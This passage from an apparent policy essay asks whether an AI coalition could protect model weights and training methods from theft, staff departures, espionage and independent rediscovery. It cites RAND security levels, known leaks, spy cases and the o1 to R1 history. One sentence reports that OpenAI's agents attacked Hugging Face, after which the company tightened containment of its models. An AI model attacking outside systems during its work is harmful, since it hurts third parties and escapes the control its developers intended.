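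Caps on outgoing data would be harder to apply in a multinational project that trained models across data centres in several countries, because those centres would have to exchange far more data than a chatbot sends in its replies. The project could cap traffic leaving its network as a whole, but not traffic between its own sites, so a thief at the least secure site could collect the weights at full speed.

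### Five levels of security

RAND grades a developer's security by the attackers it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six national security officials. They sorted attacks into five categories by the resources and skill behind them, and worked out what a developer would need to withstand each. *Verifying LLM Inference* summarises the resulting levels.

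| Security level | Attacks it should mostly stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Attempts by criminal syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking institutions, in practice those of leading states |
| 5 | Those institutions' top-priority operations |

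The same state can be the attacker at both level 4 and level 5, because the levels differ in how badly it wants the weights. A coalition would therefore need more protection if it built a much better model than anyone else's. No level guarantees safety, and level 5 is defined especially cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the upper two levels are rougher estimates than the lower ones.

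RAND has barely changed the report since publishing it. A June 2024 revision corrected the formatting and added acknowledgements and some appendix material. Separate works extend it further. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres, and assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scheme to methods, which are harder to guard because they are not stored in a single file.

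### Where the developers stand

In late 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the claim. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said that neither was fully at level 3 (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

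In Anthropic's case, the company's own documents support the claim. Its February risk report describes a programme that protects weights against most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminals and corporate spies. The programme does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so by its own account Anthropic falls somewhat short of it. According to rud.is, the August risk report keeps the same limits and adds that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments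 needed to keep cooperating on the problem.

For OpenAI, there is less evidence to check the claim against. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, by July 2025 OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and let staff see only the projects they had clearance for. OpenAI described this as part of a broader investment, not a reaction to an incident. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. SiliconANGLE reports that the company promised to protect Astra better against theft, especially by strengthening the encryption of its weights. These measures are sensible, but they don't show which attackers OpenAI could stop.

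Rosen thinks moving up a level would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which would slow development. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI raised the security standards of its research systems, mainly to contain its models rather than to keep thieves out. It says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepted such delays when its rivals did not would lose ground to them.

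A publicly funded coalition might tolerate the delays more easily, but unlike a company, it would have members who want their own copies of the weights in case the others cut them off. If, for illustration, each copy independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among ten national copies would be $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18 per cent. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the weights, so the coalition could hold them in one or two places and let members use the model through a restricted interface. But members would then again depend on somebody else's permission, which they joined to avoid.

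### Known leaks

The best-known leaks came from people the developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. RAND had these cases in mind when it counted one known leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Nobody could recall the copies, and both cases support keeping the number of recipients small.

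The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by leading AI researchers with the backing of many governments, found no confirmed public case, as of December 2025, of an outsider breaking in and taking model weights. It mentions other breaches at leading companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. In September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, sent letters asking for all known attempts to steal weights. Even full answers would cover only the attempts that companies detected.

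The absence of known cases is stronger evidence against theft by some actors than by others. A thief who wants attention, or money from many buyers, will probably publish or advertise the file, and the developer will find out, as Meta and Mistral did. A state has good reason to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

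Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model at 30 per cent. If such thefts became public nine times in ten, hearing of none should cut this estimate to about 4 per cent. If they became public one time in five, it should fall only to about 26 per cent. The starting figure is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any other. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence against another leak like LLaMA's but weak evidence against a careful theft by a state.

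A company may also fail to notice a theft. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several of its models, including Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. But its own monitoring had missed the access for several weeks, even though the operation was much less skilled than one by a state. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would treat any theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If companies had to report such incidents, the absence of a report would be stronger evidence that no theft had occurred, but companies could still report only the thefts they had noticed.

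The Chinese developer MiniMax rushed to distil Anthropic's new model when it came out, buying its answers through false accounts. This suggests that MiniMax did not have the weights, because a company that had them would not have needed to buy the answers. It is only weak evidence about whether a Chinese intelligence agency had a copy, since an agency might not share one with a commercial company.

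According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as developers close other routes by checking customers more strictly and defending against distillation. A coalition that blocks distillation well should therefore expect more attempts to steal its weights, and would need to pay for both kinds of defence.

### What the thief can do with the file

According to RAND, a thief with the weights still needs the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, and both are much easier to get than the weights. The architecture is the structure the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to work it out from the file. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2.8 terabytes takes at least 35 of them. A university could manage that, but offering the model to every office and school in a country would take many thousands of chips.

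A thief who steals a model's weights saves the whole cost of training, which could reach billions of dollars for a leading model by 2028. The thief can adapt the model to its own language or military. It can also distil the model far better than a customer can, because it sees the model's probabilities as well as its text. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, generating about 6.4 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would cost $32,000. A larger model could cost more to run, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

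The thief does not get the training recipe, including which data the developer used, which experiments failed, and how it would train the next model. A capable thief can still build on the weights, much as Cursor built its coding model from Moonshot's published weights. But the result is an improved version of the old model, while the developer is training a new one with a better recipe and probably more chips.

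*AI Security Priorities* suggests that a rival could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" by stealing weights. That seems too high for a rival only months behind. An outsider eight months behind that steals today's best model gains at most eight months, because its own models would match the stolen one within that time if its work continued at the same pace. The claim fits better for a country with no frontier developers, which might otherwise never have had such a model. But such a country usually has few chips and few people who could build on the stolen model.

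Some uses of a stolen model keep their value after better models are released. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each stage, if it has suitable tools and access. A state that held such a model for three months might break into systems that it could keep exploiting long after the model was out of date. Encryption is a similar case. Gupta reports that US officials have disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic developed software that can break some encryption standards, and that the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. But once a thief has decrypted a message, releasing a better model cannot make it secret again.

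Stolen weights help other outsiders only if the thief shares them. If China stole a coalition's model and kept it to itself, China would lose its reason to join or pay, but Sweden would gain nothing by staying out. If somebody published the weights, as happened with LLaMA, every country with enough chips would have the model for free. States have little reason to give their rivals a copy, so theft by a state would probably damage a coalition's appeal less than a leak by a careless member or customer could.

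### A stolen model that can do research

The ageing argument assumes that the stolen model cannot help build its successor. If it can do the work of AI researchers, the thief can use it to design experiments, write training code and rediscover the recipe, which the weights do not contain. The weights would then be worth far more than the months of lead they represent.

A small calculation shows by how much. One unit is the progress a developer makes in a month without AI help. Suppose an outsider's own research is eight units behind the leader's, and the leader has a model that doubles the pace of research. Doubling is one of the thresholds for counting AI research as automated in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other numbers are invented. In the last row, the thief has too few chips to run many copies of the model and test their ideas, so its pace rises by only 30 per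 cent.

| Case | Leader's progress in a year | Outsider's progress in a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Theft, with plenty of chips | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| Theft, with few chips | 24 | 15.6 | 16.4 |

Without the theft, the gap to the leader grows from 8 units to 20 in the first year. With the theft and plenty of chips, it stays at 8, so the stolen model adds 12 units of progress that year and more in each later year. The thief still does not overtake the leader, which has the same model and a head start in methods. With few chips, the theft adds only 3.6 units. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether research mainly needs ideas and code, which the model supplies, or large experiments, which it does not.

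It is unclear whether any model yet doubles the pace of research. On a test of how well Anthropic's models could substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 54.8 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Because the newer Mythos did worse than the older one, differences of a few points probably mean little, though Model 2's lead is larger than that. On a broad index of capability, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead, which Mowshowitz suspects is an underestimate. According to rud.is, Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models have reached the top of its best task-based tests.

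Anthropic recommends that once models can automate AI research, the whole industry should protect weights at roughly RAND's security level 4. It does not promise to reach that level itself, because it thinks a company acting alone could fall behind less careful rivals. It plans to fund ambitious security research and log all critical AI development. The recommendation also makes an exception for developers bound by the same enforceable safety rules, since they would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. Members of a coalition could benefit from this exception if they trusted one another's enforcement.

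Level 4 may not be enough either. It should stop the standard operations of leading states, but a model that could double the pace of a rival's research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which only level 5 is meant to withstand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that some of the necessary measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years. If a coalition started this work only once its models could do research, it would have to leave the models poorly protected or stop using them until the work was done.

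## Methods that leave with staff and spies

A developer's training recipe, which stolen weights don't include, is recorded in its code and documents and known to its staff. Staff may take it to a rival when they change jobs or, more rarely, pass it to a foreign government. A coalition would need hundreds of people with this knowledge, from many countries, and they would keep it if they left.

### Ideas, documents and skill

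An AI researcher can pass on some of what they know in a sentence, such as that a model gets much better at mathematics if it practises on problems whose answers a program can check. A rival who hears this still has to do the work, but no longer has to find out whether it is worth doing. The researcher can just as easily mention which expensive experiments failed.

A full training recipe, with its code and hundreds of settings, is too long for anyone to memorise, so anyone who wants to take it has to copy files, which may leave a record on the company's network.

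Staff also have skills they have never written down, such as recognising early that a training run is about to go wrong. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, call this tacit knowledge and distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, equations or diagrams and copy. A company can lose explicit knowledge in an afternoon, but tacit knowledge usually spreads only when skilled people move or somebody else works it out again.

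Their example is the atomic bomb. By early 1943 physicists understood the principle well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. According to the reprint of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that designing the bomb would be easy once they had enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could probably solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, who had to learn how to cast plutonium, mould high explosive without cracks or bubbles, and detonate a shell of it at every point almost simultaneously.

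Countries that later tried to copy the American bomb had to learn much of this again.

| Country | What it started with | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics and its own wartime research | 3 years (1942–45) |
| Soviet Union | A spy's diagram and description of the American bomb | 4 years (1945–49) |
| Britain | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | 5 years (1947–52) |

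The British team did not know how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. They could not cast explosives in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with PVC tape. American officials say that China later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb China had already tested, and Pakistan still took several years to master the part that compresses the core.

These dates make copying a design look harder than it was, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, and Britain had less money and fewer skilled staff to spare. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful, and one had tried to write a textbook on weapon design and given up. But many designers opposed a nuclear test ban, and the claim that their judgement depended on testing helped their case. Moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen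 bomb was also easier than building the first atomic bomb, and three of the four countries that followed the United States in doing so took less time than it had.

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying weapons has become harder. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, because weapons had become so complex that imitation no longer saved time or money. In The Washington Post, they gave the example of jet engines, in which tiny deviations from the right dimensions matter. China has since fitted its own engines to its J-20 stealth fighter, so the difficulty only delayed it. Gilli and Gilli also wrote that, by its engineers' estimate, the last 10 per cent of the work on the American F-117 took 40 per cent of the cost. They conceded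 that one stolen detail about how to make a material could be decisive for a country already at that stage.

AI methods are probably easier to copy than a jet engine. A stolen drawing still needs a skilled machinist, whereas stolen code will run if the thief has similar chips and the other software it depends on. Products can also replace skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing", and note that anyone can now buy a computer to do calculations that Los Alamos staff once did by hand. AI developers likewise get much once-scarce expertise from free software libraries, and increasingly from models that write code. Skill probably still matters most in the largest training runs, because only a few companies have ever kept so many chips working together for months.

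### The cases in court

The best-documented AI case involves Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He took written knowledge about compute infrastructure, but not the recipe for any model.

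Ding also founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. In one document, the company said it had experience with Google's platform and "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The pitch relied on his experience as well as the files. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as though he was at work.

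In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quotes an FBI official calling it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August the judge overturned the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day short of a year in prison for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months.

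Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*). The prosecutors had to prove that he took secrets, not that anyone built a working system with them, so the case provides little evidence of how much capability the files transferred.

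Elon Musk's company xAI has had less success. In August 2025 it sued a former employee for taking trade secrets, and a month later it sued OpenAI. It claimed that eight people took confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left to join OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed it for good because xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Her ruling did not decide the separate suit against the former employee.

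Trade-secret law therefore works best against someone who copies files and leaves a trail. It is much weaker against the company that hires that person, which can say it wanted the engineer, not the files. It is weaker still when the engineer copied nothing and relies on memory. It can also be slow, as Ding was sentenced more than three years after he finished copying.

### Movement between companies and countries

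A company could try to keep its methods by using non-compete clauses, which forbid staff to join competitors for a year or two. California, home to most of the leading American developers, has refused to enforce these clauses since the nineteenth century, and a law in force since 2024 extends the ban to contracts that employees signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court in Texas struck down the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Other places allow non-competes. Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain, and Chinese law permits two years if the employer pays compensation.

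Michigan began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared its inventors with those in states that still refused to enforce them, and found that Michigan's inventors became roughly 8 per cent less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for those with narrow technical specialities, which many AI researchers have. A coalition whose members enforced non-competes would probably keep some people longer, but most who wanted to leave would still do so.

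Researchers often move between American developers. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of researchers from OpenAI and other rivals, reportedly with very large pay packages. A method that gives one of these companies an advantage is therefore likely to reach the others within months, even if nobody copies a file.

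Some senior people have also moved from American companies to Chinese ones. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Both could bring years of practical judgement as well as ideas. But Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Returning staff may have helped DeepSeek, but the company did not depend on hiring many people from American companies.

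A coalition's methods would therefore flow mostly to whoever could offer its staff good jobs. American companies could do so most easily, and they are already level with the coalition or ahead of it. A country that stayed out and had no developer of its own would gain much less. If Sweden did not join, a few Swedish researchers might come home from the coalition knowing how to train a frontier model, but they would not have the chips to do it.

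### Spies inside joint projects

Two earlier international projects lost secrets through staff whom a partner had brought in. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, came with the British mission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. At Los Alamos he worked on the bomb's core and the device that starts the chain reaction. In June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki two months later.

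The Soviet team had a design of its own but decided that copying the American one was safer. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work. It did let the team pursue fewer approaches at once. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, estimated that the information saved one to two years. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had together saved the Soviet Union at least eighteen months. The Soviet copy still took longer than the original, as the table above shows, but without Fuchs it would probably have taken five or six years.

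Fuchs was also useful to Britain when it began its own bomb. He remembered Los Alamos better than his colleagues did because he had been reporting on it to the Soviets, and he alone had taken written material with him. His confession in January 1950 damaged British hopes of renewing nuclear cooperation with the United States, which American law had ended in 1946.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took secrets from a project closer to the kind of coalition that middle powers now discuss. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to jointly develop centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. In 1972 Khan joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that subcontracted for the Dutch partner. The firm had him translate secret German design documents, and in late 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in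 Almelo. The firm moved him to other work after people became suspicious, and in December 1975 he went home with designs and a list of parts suppliers.

Historians have no estimate of the time Khan saved Pakistan as well established as Holloway's for Fuchs, but the dates give a rough idea. Dutch engineers had worked on centrifuges since the 1950s, and the joint plants opened only in the 1970s. Pakistan founded its enrichment laboratory in 1976 and could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. The theft probably saved it several years, though some countries have built simpler centrifuges without stolen designs. The supplier list may have mattered as much as the drawings, since it let Pakistan order parts it could not yet make.

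Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

Neither man was on the staff of the partner he could harm most. The Americans relied on British assurances about Fuchs, although Britain's security service had information about his communist past. The Germans had to trust a Dutch subcontractor with their documents. If members of a coalition accepted one another's security checks, the coalition would in effect have the standards of its least careful member.

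### What East German spying achieved

Cases like these are a poor guide to what espionage usually yields, because historians study the spies who succeeded. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) measured the returns to a whole programme, run by East Germany's secret police, the Stasi. The Stasi had a large network of informants in Western companies and universities, and its database of what they sent back survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper describes the records, which cover 189,725 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989, with dates, sources and keywords.

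They used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. For each industry they then compared total factor productivity, the output that cannot be explained by the amount of labour and capital used, in the two Germanies. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\Delta \log\left(\frac{A_j^{W}}{A_j^{E}}\right) = \beta\, S_j + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

where $A_j^{W}$ and $A_j^{E}$ are West and East German productivity in industry $j$, and $S_j$ is the amount of information the spies had sent about it. If spying helped, the gap should have narrowed most in the industries with the most information, and $\beta$ should be negative. The controls include each side's own research and how far behind the industry was at the start.

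The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were about to improve anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson ran some tests that counted only information from informants who were already in place at the beginning, or that looked at what happened when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. The estimated benefits were somewhat larger in these tests. They also checked whether the same information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, which had no access to it, and found no effect.

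They conclude that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. An industry with 35 per cent of the Western level, for example, would have had about 30. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In the paper's 2017 version, they estimated that the average gap, which was 189 per cent in 1989, would have been only 6.3 percentage points larger, which means a ratio 2 or 3 per cent lower. They found a much bigger effect in electronics, where the gap would have been 562 per cent instead of 416.

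Even on the higher estimate, East Germany was still far behind after two decades of systematic spying. Stolen documents did not give it Western factories, suppliers or skilled workers, and spying seems to have reduced its own research. But the benefits were largest in the industries closest to the West German frontier, and came mostly from a few high-quality items. This agrees with the point about the last stages of the F-117. A coalition should therefore expect its leaked methods to help an advanced follower such as China much more than a country that is just starting.

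The study also suggests that excluding outsiders encourages spying. East Germany relied more on its informants as Western countries tightened their restrictions on selling advanced technology to the communist bloc. The informants were mostly engineers and other employees with science degrees, often in the middle ranks, so checking only senior staff would have missed many of them.

### What secrecy costs

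*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of algorithmic secrets as a separate research question. The usual safeguard is to divide work into compartments, so that each employee learns only what the job requires and one spy gets only part of the method. But researchers often solve a problem because someone in the next group has seen it before, and compartments make this less likely.

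The Manhattan Project tried both approaches. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments, but at Los Alamos he let Oppenheimer allow scientists to discuss one another's work. This helped when the physicists got stuck on compressing the core with explosives, a problem in fluid flow, which few of them knew well. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert from the British mission, supplied most of the insight they needed. Fuchs came with the same mission, and his work put him in a good position to describe the whole bomb.

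Suppose secrecy rules slow a coalition's research by a tenth, so that it makes 10.8 months of progress in a year instead of 12. The rules then protect its lead only if they prevent leaks that would bring outsiders more than 1.2 months closer each year. Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years over a four-year project, or three to six months a year, and preventing leaks on that scale would easily justify the rules. Preventing the theft of one company's chip documents might not. Slower research also leaves the members with worse models, whereas a leak reduces only their advantage over others.

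Because a few items account for most of the value, a coalition could reduce this burden by compartmentalising only those. For instance, only fifty people might have access to the details of the best training recipe, while everyone else worked openly. But it is hard to know in advance which items will matter, and the fifty would still include the people a spy agency would most want to recruit.

Vetting delays hiring and can exclude people the project needs. MacroPolo, an American research group, estimated that in 2022 people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American ones. Excluding them all would do far more damage than most spies could. Exclusion can also send knowledge abroad. The United States withdrew the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in 1950 and let him leave in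 1955 for China, where he led the country's missile programme.

Limits on travel have a similar drawback. In 2025 reporters found that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports, and that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit staff or question them about their work. But they also cut researchers off from conferences and colleagues, and would make a coalition's jobs less attractive to people who could work in California instead.

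New staff also bring in ideas, and a coalition starting behind the American companies would depend on this more than those companies do. Leicht's hiring plan works only because researchers at those companies can quit and take what they know with them. If every developer could restrict its staff from leaving as tightly as a coalition might like to restrict its own, the coalition could not hire the people it needs to start.

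## Independent rediscovery

A coalition could keep every employee, file and model output to itself and still lose its advantage, because outsiders might work out the same methods on their own. No rule or security measure prevents this. If rediscovery is quick, secrecy delays outsiders only briefly, however much the coalition spends on it.

### What counts as rediscovery

An outsider independently rediscovers a method when it finds the method without using the first finder's outputs, papers or people. A company that trains on the first model's answers is distilling that model, and one that hires an engineer who worked on it gains her knowledge of the method. Few cases in AI meet this definition, because most followers have had weaker kinds of help than these.

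Some outsiders build from published work. They still have to get the method working, but they are copying, and a coalition could have stopped them by not publishing it.

Others learn only that something is possible. Suppose there are ten promising ways to improve a model, each costs $20 million to try, and one works. A developer that tries them in random order will spend $110 million on average. An outsider who hears that a rival has succeeded, but not how, expects to spend the same but knows that one of them will work. If it also hears which one, it spends $20 million. A product announcement usually reveals that something worked and often part of how. Epoch AI calls the rush that follows a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once somebody had done it.

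Two teams that read the same papers and use the same chips may take the same next step without knowing of each other. A coalition can't prevent this, because the shared inputs are already public.

### Multiple discovery

Historians have long known that scientists often make the same discovery separately. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 such cases in 1922, according to Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*

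The sociologist Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries with only one finder need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". Many appear to have one finder only because the others heard the news and stopped. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are looking at the problem. All these conditions hold for AI.

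Merton's best evidence is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without seeing his work, so these cases pass the strict test. But Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law of electric force about a dozen years after Cavendish found it, and Georg Ohm published his law of electric current more than forty years after Cavendish found it. Merton's argument is about whether someone else will make a discovery, and a coalition with a lead of months needs to know when.

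A simple model gives the chance that a secret stays with its finder. If many outsiders each have a small, independent chance of finding a method in a given period, the number $k$ who do so follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of finders. If $\mu$ is 1, at least one outsider finds the method 63 per cent of the time. If it is 0.1, only about 10 per cent of the time.

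Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested the idea in *Is Science Inevitable?*, using more than 40 million journal articles. They counted a multiple discovery when several papers independently displaced the same earlier one, meaning that later researchers cited them instead. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples, but that some have far more finders than the Poisson model predicts. This probably means that some next steps are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone, so a coalition can't expect all its methods to stay secret for about the same time. The measure is loose, because two papers may replace the same source without making the same discovery, and both had that source as a shared input.

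### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the hardest case in AI to classify. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the first such model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions. The company disclosed little about its method except that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its reasoning trace productively and needed little data. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* notes that OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training details.

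The hint was still valuable, because the ingredients were public. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as an extension of a trick that people had been exploring since a paper of May 2022, which was to tell a model to think step by step. DeepSeek already had a suitable form of reinforcement learning. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published a method called GRPO, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem and the program compares them with one another. Each attempt gets a weight

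$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $s$ the standard deviation. If four of sixteen attempts are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and published R1 in January 2025. R1 began with an experiment, R1-Zero, which Millidge cites because it learned without worked solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to cover R1, explains that DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, V3-Base. DeepSeek used simple rules to set the rewards, matching the final answer, running the code and checking that the reasoning was in the right format.

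R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company therefore trained R1 in stages. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model write many solutions, kept the best, added ordinary material such as writing tasks, and trained on the mixture. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful.

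R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek found the method for itself, because training with a program that checks answers doesn't require a teacher model. The evidence for R1 is weaker, because its training began with a few thousand good examples, and o1's hidden reasoning, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting, would have been useful at that stage. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that they had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web text, some of it written by other models. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check their account.

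The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek developed R1 independently from inputs OpenAI also had, knowing that a reasoning model was possible and roughly how to build one. It remains unproven whether DeepSeek also had o1's outputs. If it didn't, hiding o1's reasoning delayed DeepSeek very little, and OpenAI could have delayed it more only by not disclosing o1 at all. Anyone who built a reasoning model after R1 could follow DeepSeek's published recipe, so a single outsider that publishes its methods can undo the secrecy of the developers ahead of it.

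DeepSeek was one of several developers that released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch has also heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after the announcement. Even if true, this would fail the test on people, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

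### AlphaFold 2

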